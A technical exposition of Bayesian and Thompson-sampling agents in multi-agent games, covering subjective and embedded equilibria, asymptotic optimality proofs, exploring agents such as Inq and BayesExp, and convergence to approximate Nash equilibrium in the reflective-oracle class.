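Agent 1's belief is natural. Agents 2 and 3 act independently under each custom, and agent 1 treats their actions as correlated only because it doesn't know which custom they share. An agent with an independent prior over each opponent, as Kalai and Lehrer require, can't represent this uncertainty.

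Fudenberg and Levine prove that, in their setting, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium if everyone can identify a deviator, beliefs about different opponents are independent, and each player has a single belief. They include the last condition because they also consider large populations whose members take turns in a role. Some members may try an action and learn its consequences while others never do, so the population can mix actions that no single belief would justify.

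### What games in the reflective class lack

None of these conditions is guaranteed for a general game in the reflective class. Rewards arrive as part of the percepts, so an agent has to learn them and may hold false beliefs about rewards it has never received. Its observations may not show what the other agents did. Its prior is over whole environments and doesn't separate the opponents from each other or from the rules of the game. Wyeth and colleagues point out that even a prior over combinations of a game and the opponents' policies would still be a joint prior, which can represent any collusion among the opponents and even between them and the game.

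Kalai and Lehrer studied games with unknown payoffs and limited observations in *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1995). One application is the multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown odds. A single player who has settled on an inferior machine, and wrongly believes that the others are worse, is in a subjective equilibrium. With only one player, a Nash equilibrium is the best possible play, so a subjective equilibrium may not be a Nash equilibrium even without opponents.

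Private observations cause another complication when there are several agents. Suppose that at the first step of a game, two agents each see a red or green light, with both colours equally likely and always the same for both agents. From then on, they are rewarded whenever they choose the same action. Both agents choose α after red and β after green. To someone who hasn't seen the lights, each agent seems equally likely to choose α or β, yet their choices always match. Agents who randomised independently couldn't achieve this, so if we ignore the lights, the play from the second step on doesn't look like a Nash equilibrium.

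Game theorists describe this with a correlation device, which sends each agent a private message, possibly correlated with the others, before the game begins. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, each agent's policy is a best response given its own message. For a game that has already run for some time, each agent's private history serves as its message.

In a *subjective* correlated equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal under its beliefs given its message, and those beliefs correctly predict what the agent will observe. Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayes-optimal agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate version of this equilibrium. For every ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, each agent's predictions of its own future are within ε of the truth.

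When Leike and colleagues say that policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium at step $t$, they evaluate each agent's policy given that agent's own history, from which the agent may learn something about what the others have seen. For the game that starts at step $t$, this is a correlated equilibrium with the histories as messages. When all the agents have seen the same things, as in Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games, the messages are identical and this is the same as an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

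Kalai and Lehrer's result implies little about how well the agents play. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any game, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs. These beliefs are an extreme form of the dogmatic prior. Each agent correctly predicts what happens while it follows its policy, and is certain that any deviation would bring a reward of 0 forever. So even an agent that loses every round of matching pennies can be in a subjective equilibrium.

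This argument doesn't cover every randomised policy. An agent that takes two actions with positive probability must predict the consequences of both correctly, so if one action is worse, the agent knows it should drop that action.

The result allows beliefs that don't come from learning with a broad prior. An agent that gives some weight to every environment in the reflective class won't forever follow a routine it knows is worth nothing, because some of those environments would reward it for leaving. Bayesian learning with such a prior therefore excludes some of the worst subjective equilibria, but many remain in which agents do far worse than they could.

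### Agents that predict their own actions

The self-predicting agents that Meulemans and colleagues study can depart from Nash equilibrium even when they know the game and see every action. They are called embedded agents because they treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Each spreads its belief over "universes". A universe λ gives the probability of the agent's own actions as well as of its percepts. An embedded agent that considers taking action $a$ after history $h$ predicts the next percept $e$ by

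$$\rho(e\mid ha) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid ha)\,\lambda(e\mid ha), \qquad w(\lambda\mid ha) = w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

Here ρ is the average of all the universes, weighted by the agent's beliefs. The second formula raises the weight of universes in which the agent was likely to take action $a$. An ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't make this update, because its hypotheses concern only its environment, and its own choice gives it no new evidence about the environment.

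This update makes an agent's own choice evidence about a copy's choice. The agent doesn't have to believe that it influences the copy, since the two may act independently in each universe, just as agents 2 and 3 did under each custom.

A set of policies and beliefs is a subjective embedded equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy maximises its expected reward when it predicts the consequences of its actions with $\rho(e \mid ha)$.
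2. Each agent's ρ gives every history, including the agent's own actions, its true probability.

The second condition causes a difficulty when an agent is certain to cooperate. In that case ρ gives defection probability zero, so the formula for what would follow a defection divides by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define this prediction as the limit of the predictions made by beliefs that give every action positive probability. For two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma once, they use the belief that both cooperate with probability $1-\delta$ and both defect with probability $\delta$, and let $\delta$ shrink to zero. For every positive $\delta$, and also in the limit, an agent that learned it was about to defect would be certain that its copy was defecting too.

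Each agent therefore expects 3/4 from cooperating and 1/4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Since both cooperate, their predictions are correct, and mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because that requires each agent's policy to be a best response to the other agent's policy, held fixed.

### How copies learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues also show that agents can learn to cooperate without being told that they are copies. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a discount factor of 0, so each cares only about the current round. Each starts with probability κ that the other follows the same policy as itself, and otherwise believes that the other's policy is an independent draw from a common prior. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

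$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would defect in all of these rounds. The copy hypothesis gains support because it predicted that the two agents would always act alike.

Cooperating gains 1/2 if the other agent is a copy, because both then get 3/4 instead of 1/4. If the other is not a copy, cooperating loses 1/4, whatever the other does. An agent should therefore cooperate once the probability of a copy exceeds 1/3. Suppose that κ = 0.1 and $m_k = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 2^{-k}$, so a fifth of the policies, by prior weight, never stop defecting. The probability of a copy is 0.331 after five rounds and 0.343 after six, so both agents defect for six rounds and cooperate from the seventh round on.

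With κ = 0.05, the probability never rises above 0.21, and both agents defect forever. Mutual defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, so the prior determines which of the two equilibria the agents reach. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours a high κ, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much code as describing two different ones of similar complexity.

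Their convergence theorem for repeated games assumes that each agent knows its own rewards, sees every action, and plays exactly optimally given its predictions. It also assumes that each agent's mixture ρ gives every finite history a positive probability and contains a grain of truth about the universe the agent is in. This universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on ρ, so this last assumption is another version of the grain of truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles and with a related construction of their own.

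Under these assumptions, for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, ε bounds the error in each agent's predictions, whereas in an ε-Nash equilibrium it bounds the value each agent loses by not playing a best response. If the agents' beliefs don't link their own actions to the others', the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's, and play eventually resembles that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

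### Can embedded beliefs be objectively right?

Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, intended as the counterpart of Nash equilibrium for embedded agents. All the agents share a distribution $q$ over the ways in which their policies might depend on one another. An agent uses $q$ to predict what the others would do if it took an action that it never takes, and the true probabilities for actions that it does take. The distribution comes from outside the agents, for example from a designer who has a program play against copies of itself.

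When two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if $q$ reflects the fact that they are copies, but not if $q$ treats them as independent. The actual policies don't determine which $q$ to use, because they don't determine what would have happened if one copy had defected. Someone who thinks the other copy would still have cooperated can reject the $q$ that supports cooperation. Embedded equilibrium is therefore objective only relative to a choice of $q$.

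Even in a known repeated game, a subjective embedded equilibrium may lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. For example, suppose two agents play a single round in which each can sit out, show heads or show tails. If both sit out, each gets 0.4. If only one shows a penny, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both show a penny, they play matching pennies, where agent 1 gets 1 if the pennies match and agent 2 gets 1 if they don't.

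Suppose agent 1 believes that if it showed a penny, agent 2 would show the opposite side, while agent 2 believes that if it showed a penny, agent 1 would show the same side. Both expect to lose, so both sit out, and neither observes anything that contradicts its belief. But no shared $q$ can justify both decisions. In the cases where both agents show pennies under $q$, the pennies either match at least half the time or differ at least half the time. One of the agents therefore expects at least 1/2 from showing its better side, more than the 0.4 it gets by sitting out.

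Meulemans and colleagues avoid such disagreements by assuming that all the agents start with the same mixture. This is a strong assumption, because each agent has to share the others' beliefs about how their policies are linked. Under this assumption, they prove that play in a repeated game comes within ε of the play of an ε-embedded equilibrium.

Embedded agents have subjective equilibria that ordinary Bayesian agents lack only when the game is known. In an unknown game, an ordinary agent can give some probability to an environment that copies its actions, so that cooperating *causes* the other side to cooperate. If this probability starts at 0.1 and the agent otherwise expects an independent opponent, the calculation above is unchanged, and two such agents also switch to cooperation in the seventh round. Each comes to believe, falsely, that the other copies its actions. Either could discover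 the mistake by defecting once, which would also earn it 1 instead of 3/4, but neither defects again.

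## How Thompson sampling learns in an unknown environment

A Bayes-optimal agent keeps a false belief when it expects to lose too much reward by testing it. A Thompson-sampling agent runs such tests from time to time, because it acts on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior, the probabilities it gives to the environments in its class after everything it has seen. It therefore draws a hypothesis with 10 per cent of the posterior one time in ten on average, and acts on it even if that looks like a poor choice under the posterior as a whole.

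William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that it is asymptotically optimal for any countable class of environments, without assuming that the environments are Markov or that mistakes are reversible. The agent only needs a prior that gives the true environment a positive weight. The result covers a single agent, but its environment may contain other agents, which is why the equilibrium theorem can build on it.

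### The algorithm

Choose positive numbers $\varepsilon_1 \geq \varepsilon_2 \geq \dots$ that tend to 0. Starting at step 1, the agent repeats two instructions:

1. Draw an environment ρ with probability $w(\rho \mid h_{<t})$, where $t$ is the current step.
2. Follow $\pi^*_\rho$, an optimal policy for ρ, for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

The agent updates its posterior at every step but uses it only when it draws an environment. If the percepts refute the drawn environment ρ halfway through a commitment, the agent still follows ρ's optimal policy until the commitment ends.

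With a discount factor of 0.9, a commitment lasts 22 steps for ε = 0.1, 44 steps for ε = 0.01 and 66 steps for ε = 0.001. Commitments grow without limit as ε shrinks to zero, but slowly. If $\varepsilon_t = 1/(t+1)$, the agent draws an environment at steps 1, 8, 29, 62, 102 and 146, and around step one million it commits for only 132 steps.

A policy has to give action probabilities for every history, while the algorithm seems to need a private memory of the last draw. Wyeth and colleagues write the policy without one. Let $t'$ be the step of the last draw, which depends only on the discount function and the numbers $\varepsilon_t$. Then

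$$\pi_T(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\rho} w(\rho \mid h_{<t'})\;\frac{\prod_{k=t'}^{t-1}\pi^*_\rho(a_k \mid h_{<k})}{\prod_{k=t'}^{t-1}\pi_T(a_k \mid h_{<k})}\;\pi^*_\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

The fraction shifts probability towards the environments whose optimal policies would have taken the actions the agent has taken since $t'$. So someone who sees only the history can work out which draws are still possible and what the agent is likely to do next.

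### Why the agent commits for a whole horizon

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor and gives equal probability to a reward ten steps to the left and a reward ten steps to the right. If it drew a new hypothesis at every step, it would be equally likely to move left or right each time, because nothing it saw on the way would change the odds. It would need 100 steps on average to reach either end, while an agent that commits to one hypothesis for 22 steps gets there in ten.

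The problem gets worse when only one unlikely hypothesis recommends a plan. If this hypothesis has weight $w$ and the others recommend different actions throughout, an agent that resamples its hypothesis at every step completes $H$ steps of the plan with probability $w^H$. For $w = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, this is one in ten billion. An agent that keeps its sampled hypothesis for the whole plan completes it with probability $w$, regardless of length. The difference matters most when the effective horizon grows with the agent's age, because $w^H$ then tends to 0, while the committed agent's probability does not.

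The agent follows a plan for an effective horizon because the rewards within it make up all but a fraction ε of the plan's value. In that time the agent can observe nearly everything that could make the plan worth following. The sequence $\varepsilon_t$ tends to 0 so that the fraction of the value that comes after this period also tends to 0.

### Four kinds of asymptotic optimality

Let μ be the true environment, and let

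$$X_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

be the gap between the optimal value and the policy's value at step $t$. The gap depends on the history, which is random, so there are several ways for it to tend to 0. In the strong form that Lattimore and Hutter defined, the gap itself tends to 0 with probability 1, and in their weak form only its average over time does. A policy can also be asymptotically optimal in two other ways, if in every environment of the class

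- *in mean*: the expected value of $X_t$ tends to 0;
- *in probability*: for every ε > 0, the probability that $X_t$ exceeds ε tends to 0.

Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent here. Since the gap lies between 0 and 1,

$$\varepsilon\,P(X_t > \varepsilon) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[X_t] \;\leq\; \varepsilon + P(X_t > \varepsilon)$$

The strong form implies all the others. Leike and colleagues point out that neither the weak form nor optimality in mean implies the other. Three patterns for the gap show the differences:

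| Gap | Strong | Weak | In mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise 0 | no | yes | no |
| 1 at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently, otherwise 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 throughout the steps from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$ with probability $1/k$, independently for each $k \geq 1$, otherwise 0 | no | no | yes |

In the last pattern, the chance of a bad stretch tends to 0, but infinitely many bad stretches occur with probability 1. Each is long enough that the average gap at its end is at least 1/2.

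The random events in the table happen before the agent acts and are part of its history. A coin the agent has not yet tossed affects the gap only through its average. Suppose an agent cares only about the next reward, and at each step $t$ it uses a fresh coin toss to take an action worth 0 instead of one worth 1 with probability $1/t$. Its gap at step $t$ is $1/t$, which tends to 0, so it meets the strong criterion even though it makes infinitely many mistakes with probability 1. In this way, a randomising policy can achieve what Lattimore and Hutter proved impossible for deterministic policies.

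### The true environment keeps its weight

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. They first show that the posterior weight of the true environment can't tend to 0. This weight equals the prior weight times the ratio of the percepts' probability under the true environment to their probability under the mixture. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this ratio stays above some positive number with probability 1. Unlucky percepts may lower the weight, but the probability that it ever drops below a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1 per cent.

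So the agent repeatedly draws the true environment, and each time it spends a whole horizon following an optimal policy for it. This alone doesn't ensure that the policies it follows after other draws perform well.

### Predictions merge on the path the agent takes

Let $D(\nu^\pi, \rho^\pi \mid h_{<t})$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that ν and ρ give to any future event when the agent follows π. The average disagreement with the mixture ξ, weighted by the posterior, is

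$$F^\pi(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,D(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t})$$

Its expected value under the true environment tends to 0 for any policy π:

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[F^\pi] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\xi[F^\pi] \;=\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\big[D(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t})\big] \;\to\; 0$$

The inequality holds because μ has weight $w(\mu)$ in the mixture ξ, so an expectation under ξ is at least $w(\mu)$ times the same expectation under μ. The equality follows from Bayes' rule. By the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, which also underlies Kalai and Lehrer's result, the mixture's predictions would merge with ν's if ν were true, so each term of the last sum tends to 0.

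Environments that disagree noticeably with the mixture about the results of π therefore lose almost all of their combined weight. This also happens with a Bayes-optimal agent, but that agent can still follow a poor policy, because environments may agree about the results of the policy it follows and disagree about the results of every alternative.

### Agreement extends to every plan the agent might draw

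If an environment ν keeps a posterior weight of at least $c$, then at any step a Thompson-sampling agent with policy $\pi_T$ follows ν's optimal policy through the next effective horizon with probability at least $c^2$. The bound is $c^2$ rather than $c$ because the horizon usually extends past the point where the agent next samples an environment, so the agent may have to draw ν twice in a row.

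The probability of any particular continuation is a product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. If the agent follows the same policy in μ and in ρ, the first factor is the same in both. Under $\pi_T$ this factor is at least $c^2$ times what it is under $\pi^*_\nu$, so for events within the horizon

$$D(\mu^{\pi^*_\nu}, \rho^{\pi^*_\nu} \mid h_{<t}) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{c^2}\,D(\mu^{\pi_T}, \rho^{\pi_T} \mid h_{<t})$$

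With $c = 0.1$, if μ and ρ differ by at most 0.0001 in the results of the agent's own policy, they differ by at most 0.01 in the results of following ν's plan. No such bound exists for a Bayes-optimal agent, which may give probability 0 to every plan but one.

Now let ρ be the environment that the agent has drawn, and suppose that μ and ρ give each of the two plans $\pi^*_\mu$ and $\pi^*_\rho$ values that differ by at most κ. This bound includes the small part of the value beyond the horizon. Then, at the current history,

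$$V^*_\mu = V_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu} \leq V_\rho^{\pi^*_\mu} + \kappa \leq V_\rho^{\pi^*_\rho} + \kappa \leq V_\mu^{\pi^*_\rho} + 2\kappa$$

The middle step holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best plan in ρ. If κ is 0.02, the plan the agent has drawn is within 0.04 of the best possible in the true environment.

A candidate environment can lead the agent to a suboptimal plan in two ways. It may predict too much reward for that plan, in which case the agent eventually samples the environment, follows the plan, and receives less reward than predicted. Or it may predict too little reward for the optimal plan, in which case the agent finds this out when it samples the true environment and follows the optimal plan. In both cases, the candidate environment loses posterior weight.

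### Why the result holds only in mean

If the class is infinite, no single $c > 0$ is a lower bound on all the weights. Leike and colleagues therefore choose a finite set of environments that holds more than $1-\delta$ of the posterior and whose weights do not tend to 0. The argument works for draws from this set, except for a few environments that still disagree too much with the mixture. By adding up the probabilities of failure, they find that for all positive β and δ there is a step after which the gap at any given step is below 6β with probability at least $1-6\delta$. Thompson sampling is therefore asymptotically optimal in probability, and so also in mean.

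The proof gives no convergence rate, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete one is probably impossible for such large classes. The posterior settles on environments that nothing the agent does can distinguish from the true one, so it doesn't have to single out the true environment. The optimal policies of these environments are nearly optimal in the true one.

Each draw has some chance of leading to a bad plan. This chance tends to 0, but the agent draws infinitely often, so bad plans can recur forever. Leike and colleagues show this with an example, simplified here, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the environment $\nu_\infty$, an agent at home gets a reward of 1/2 whenever it plays β. Playing α takes it one step away, and from there β brings it home, both with no reward. A second α instead takes it to a dead end, from which it needs another step to get home, and it gets no reward for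 either step. For each $k$ there is also an environment $\nu_k$ in which, from step $k$ on, two αs in a row lead to a reward of 1 at every later step.

Suppose $\nu_\infty$ is true. A failed trial of the α path at step $t$ refutes every $\nu_k$ with $k \leq t$, but it is no evidence against the later ones. If the prior gives weight 1/2 to $\nu_\infty$ and $\frac{1}{2k(k+1)}$ to each $\nu_k$, the later ones together have weight $1/(t+2)$ after the trial. Thompson sampling therefore never stops trying the α path, but it does so less and less often. After a trial at step 98, for example, at most one draw in a hundred leads to another trial.

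In every trial, once the agent has played the first α, its best option is to turn back, which is worth 0.45. But the agent has committed to its plan, and every plan that includes the first α also includes the second, so the value of continuing is at most 0.405. This gap of at least 0.045 occurs infinitely often with probability 1, so Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

An agent that drew again after the first α would almost always turn back, so its gap there would be small. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing at every step would give strong asymptotic optimality under strong assumptions on the discount function, but they don't prove it. They also leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*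 both state that it is, but they cite the 2016 paper, which proves only optimality in mean.

### A penalty that does not exist

The effect of random draws can be seen with the dogmatic prior that kept agent 2 losing in matching pennies. Agent 1 now repeats α, α, β whatever happens, so agent 2 faces a fixed environment. As before, agent 2 has always played α and assigns 90 per cent of its posterior to the hypothesis that playing anything else brings a permanent penalty, which is enough to keep a Bayes-optimal agent playing α forever. It assigns the other 10 per cent to the truth, that there is no penalty.

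A Thompson-sampling agent with the same beliefs samples the penalty environment nine times out of ten, and each time it then keeps to its routine for a whole commitment. Its posterior doesn't change during this time, because both environments predict the same percepts under the routine. On average, the agent first samples the true environment on its tenth draw. With commitments of 44 steps, this means about 400 steps of routine play, and the chance that the agent still hasn't departed from its routine after 44 draws is 1 per cent.

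When the agent draws the true environment, it plays β, β, α in time with its opponent's cycle. It departs from its routine on the first or second step, depending on where in the cycle it makes the draw, and wins that round. The win rules out the penalty, so the agent's posterior for the true environment jumps from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. From then on the agent always draws the true environment and wins every round, and its value rises from about one third to 1.

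The waiting time depends on the prior. If "no penalty" had a weight of one in a million, the agent would need a million draws on average, or more than 44 million steps. The agent tests a penalty whether or not it is real, so if this one had been real, the agent would have lost all its future reward.

If the agent's class contains its own mixture, as the reflective class does, the agent can also draw the mixture and then follow the Bayes-optimal plan for a horizon. Leike and colleagues note that the mixture's prior weight can be arbitrarily close to 1, and that its posterior weight stays the same. If that weight is 99 per cent, the agent nearly always makes the Bayes-optimal choice. The theorem still applies because, on the remaining draws, the agent tests plans that a Bayes-optimal agent would never try. After enough of these tests, the Bayes-optimal plan itself becomes nearly optimal.

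Without such a prior, a Thompson-sampling agent can do much worse, by its own beliefs, than a Bayes-optimal agent. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first is known to be nearly the best. Suppose it pays 0.95, exactly one of 100 others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent plays the first machine forever and gives up 0.05 per step. The Thompson-sampling agent never plays it, because under every hypothesis some other machine is better. On average, it tries about 50 machines that pay nothing before it finds the right one, and it stays at each for at least 22 steps. It then needs more than 20,000 steps at the right machine to make up the lost reward.

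### Other exploring agents

In an ordinary slot-machine problem, an agent can explore by taking a random action with a small, shrinking probability. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains why this fails in general environments. Suppose the agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and an action reveals something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of explorations at these steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 over the agent's whole life, and less than one in a thousand after step 1,024. If the probability shrinks more slowly, exploration fails in the same way when the opportunities are rarer. A Thompson-sampling agent avoids this problem because each hypothesis it draws specifies when to act.

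BayesExp and Inq, two other agents with guarantees in general environments, explore in order to gain information:

| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | when it draws an environment with a different optimal plan | in mean | any |
| BayesExp | when the expected information exceeds a shrinking threshold | weak | must grow more slowly than the agent's age |
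| Inq | at random, more often when it expects more information | strong | must stay bounded |

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter's BayesExp explores in bursts, each lasting one effective horizon. During a burst it follows the policy it expects to change its beliefs most, regardless of reward. It therefore learns the consequences of any course of action, whereas a Thompson-sampling agent learns only about plans that are optimal in some environment it considers likely. For example, a Thompson-sampling agent may never find out what happens after an action that yields little reward under every hypothesis, and it doesn't need to know this to act well.

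Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Most of the time Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action. The information it gains from new percepts $h'$ after a history $h$ is a measure of how far its beliefs move:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log\frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

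For every length $m$, Inq considers the $m$-step expedition from which it expects the most information. It takes that expedition's next action with probability

$$\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\}$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expected information from the whole expedition and η is a constant. Inq also considers expeditions it could have begun on earlier steps, so it has some chance of completing any of them.

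In the example with the imaginary penalty, a single departure in the first or second round of the cycle would settle the question. Its expected information is 0.9 log(1/0.9) + 0.1 log(1/0.1), or about 0.33 nats. With η = 1, this one-step expedition alone therefore makes Inq depart with a probability of about one third in each of these rounds. A Thompson-sampling agent would take about 400 steps.

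Inq is slower to make discoveries that take several steps, because it makes a new random decision at each step. A three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36 per step, so Inq completes a given one at most about once in 47,000 attempts, unless other expeditions recommend the same actions. Its designers accept this because if an agent committed to long expeditions, its value would plummet infinitely often, as happens with Thompson sampling in the α path example.

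The proof that Inq is strongly optimal assumes that the prior has finite entropy, meaning that $\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$ is finite. The total information that the agent can expect to gain is then finite too, so the probability of exploring tends to 0 with probability 1. Inq follows each expedition with a probability proportional to its expected information, so even the most informative expeditions must eventually offer little new information. Inq's mixture then predicts the results of any plan of a given length correctly, and the Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal. The argument covers each fixed length separately, so it fails if the effective horizon keeps growing. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in the class of all computable environments.

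They also compared Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp in simulations. Each agent searched a grid for a single cell that gave a reward with probability 0.75 on each visit, and the results were averaged over 50 runs. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp did about equally well, and both beat Thompson sampling. But the agents planned only six steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.99, so their plans ignored 94 per cent of the discount weight. When the Thompson-sampling agent drew an environment with the reward more than six steps away, it moved at random instead of walking there. The result therefore shows a weakness of Thompson sampling with short planning, which the ideal agent in the theorem doesn't share.

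*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee that gives up asymptotic optimality for safety. Mentee explores by letting a mentor choose the action, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring to it.

### Which of these agents belong to the reflective class

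To use an exploring agent in a game, one must also show that its policy belongs to the reflective class. If it doesn't, the other agents' priors may not contain a grain of truth about it. Wyeth and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling belongs to the class if the prior weights add up to 1 and a program can compute both these weights and the discount weights' remaining totals $\Gamma_t$ to any desired precision. In the proof, a program with the oracle approximates the posterior weights and the action probabilities of each optimal policy, and therefore the whole sum in the formula for $\pi_T$ above.

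The second condition excludes the usual version of AIXI's prior, whose weights add up to less than 1, so an agent sampling from it sometimes draws no environment. The oracle can fill in the probability missing from the mixture's predictions, which is enough for a Bayes-optimal agent, but a Thompson-sampling agent needs the weights themselves. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the results might not add up to 1.

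There seems to be no such proof for BayesExp or Inq. Leike's thesis describes a limit-computable weakly optimal agent, but this isn't sufficient, because some limit-computable policies lie outside the reflective class. Inq's optimality theorem holds for any countable class that contains the true environment, as long as the prior has finite entropy, so it covers the reflective class when the horizon is bounded. The remaining step is to prove that a program with the oracle can carry out Inq's policy. The program would have to approximate the expected information from each expedition and break ties between expeditions.

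## The proof that Thompson-sampling agents reach approximate Nash equilibrium

A Thompson-sampling agent becomes nearly optimal in every environment of its class. To each agent, the game together with the other agents' policies is an environment. If that environment is in the agent's class, its policy becomes nearly a best response to the others, and when this holds for every agent, their policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof is short, and the main difficulty is showing that the environment is still in the class when the other agents also use Thompson sampling.

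### The theorem

Leike and colleagues announced the theorem without a proof, which Leike gives in his thesis. Wyeth and colleagues prove it again for any finite number of actions. It makes two assumptions:

1. A program with the reflective oracle can compute the probabilities of the game σ to any precision.
2. Each of the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ is in the reflective class $\mathcal{P}^O_{\text{refl}}$ and is asymptotically optimal in mean in the class of environments $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$.

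Then for every ε > 0 and every agent $i$,

$$\sigma^{\pi_{1:n}}\Big[\,V^*_{\sigma_i}(h^i_{<t}) - V^{\pi_i}_{\sigma_i}(h^i_{<t}) < \varepsilon\,\Big] \to 1 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Here $\sigma^{\pi_{1:n}}$ is the probability distribution over everything that can happen when the $n$ policies play σ. The inequality in the brackets defines an ε-best response.

The theorem applies to any policy that satisfies the second assumption, not only Thompson sampling, and different agents may use different policies. The first assumption allows games that no ordinary program can compute, such as a game whose referee is a Bayes-optimal agent with a prior over the reflective class.

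### Opponents that learn are still a fixed environment

Agent $i$'s subjective environment $\sigma_i$ is in $\mathcal{M}^O_{\text{refl}}$, because a program with the oracle can approximate every factor in its formula and the formula's two sums are finite. For example, against one opponent with two actions and two possible percepts, the sum for step 10 has $4^{10}$ terms, about a million. The program can therefore compute the quotient, unless the denominator is zero.

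The denominator is zero only for histories that agent $i$ can't reach under any policy, such as one with a reward of 1/2 in matching pennies. On such a history the program may run forever, and the oracle then completes its output with arbitrary probabilities. This doesn't matter, because the history never occurs.

In this proof, each agent's environment is fixed even though the other players are learning too, because an opponent's policy already specifies how it will respond to everything it might see. For example, suppose an opponent in matching pennies needs about 50 rounds to notice and exploit a repeated pattern. To agent $i$, this is an environment in which repeating the pattern works well for about 50 rounds and badly afterwards. The reflective class contains environments like this because it doesn't require them to be Markov.

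### From an expected gap to a probability

Since $\sigma_i$ is in the class and $\pi_i$ is asymptotically optimal in mean over that class, agent $i$'s expected gap at step $t$ tends to 0 as $t$ grows. The probability of a gap of ε or more is at most the expected gap divided by ε, so it also tends to 0. This proves the theorem. For example, if the expected gap is 0.01, the probability of a gap of 0.1 or more is at most 10 per cent.

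A Nash equilibrium requires all the agents to play best responses at the same time. The probability that at least one agent has a large gap is at most the sum of the individual probabilities:

$$P(X_t^i \geq \varepsilon \text{ for some } i) \leq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}[X_t^i]$$

With three agents and an expected gap of 0.01 each, the agents are in a 0.1-Nash equilibrium with a probability of at least 70 per cent. The bound holds even if the gaps depend on one another, as they may when the agents share one game. The probability rises to at least 99 per cent if the three expected gaps add up to 0.001. Since the number of agents is finite, the sum of their expected gaps tends to 0, so for every ε the probability of an ε-Nash equilibrium tends to 1.

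Leike points out that the agents may use different discount functions, draw hypotheses at different steps and converge at different speeds. Each agent's gap is measured with its own discount function, and the joint statement holds only once the slowest agent has converged.

The argument for agent $i$ uses only agent $i$'s optimality and the assumption that the other agents' policies are in the class. If one agent learns and the rest follow foolish policies from the class, the learner's policy still becomes an approximate best response to them, although the group may not reach an equilibrium.

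### Thompson sampling is in the class

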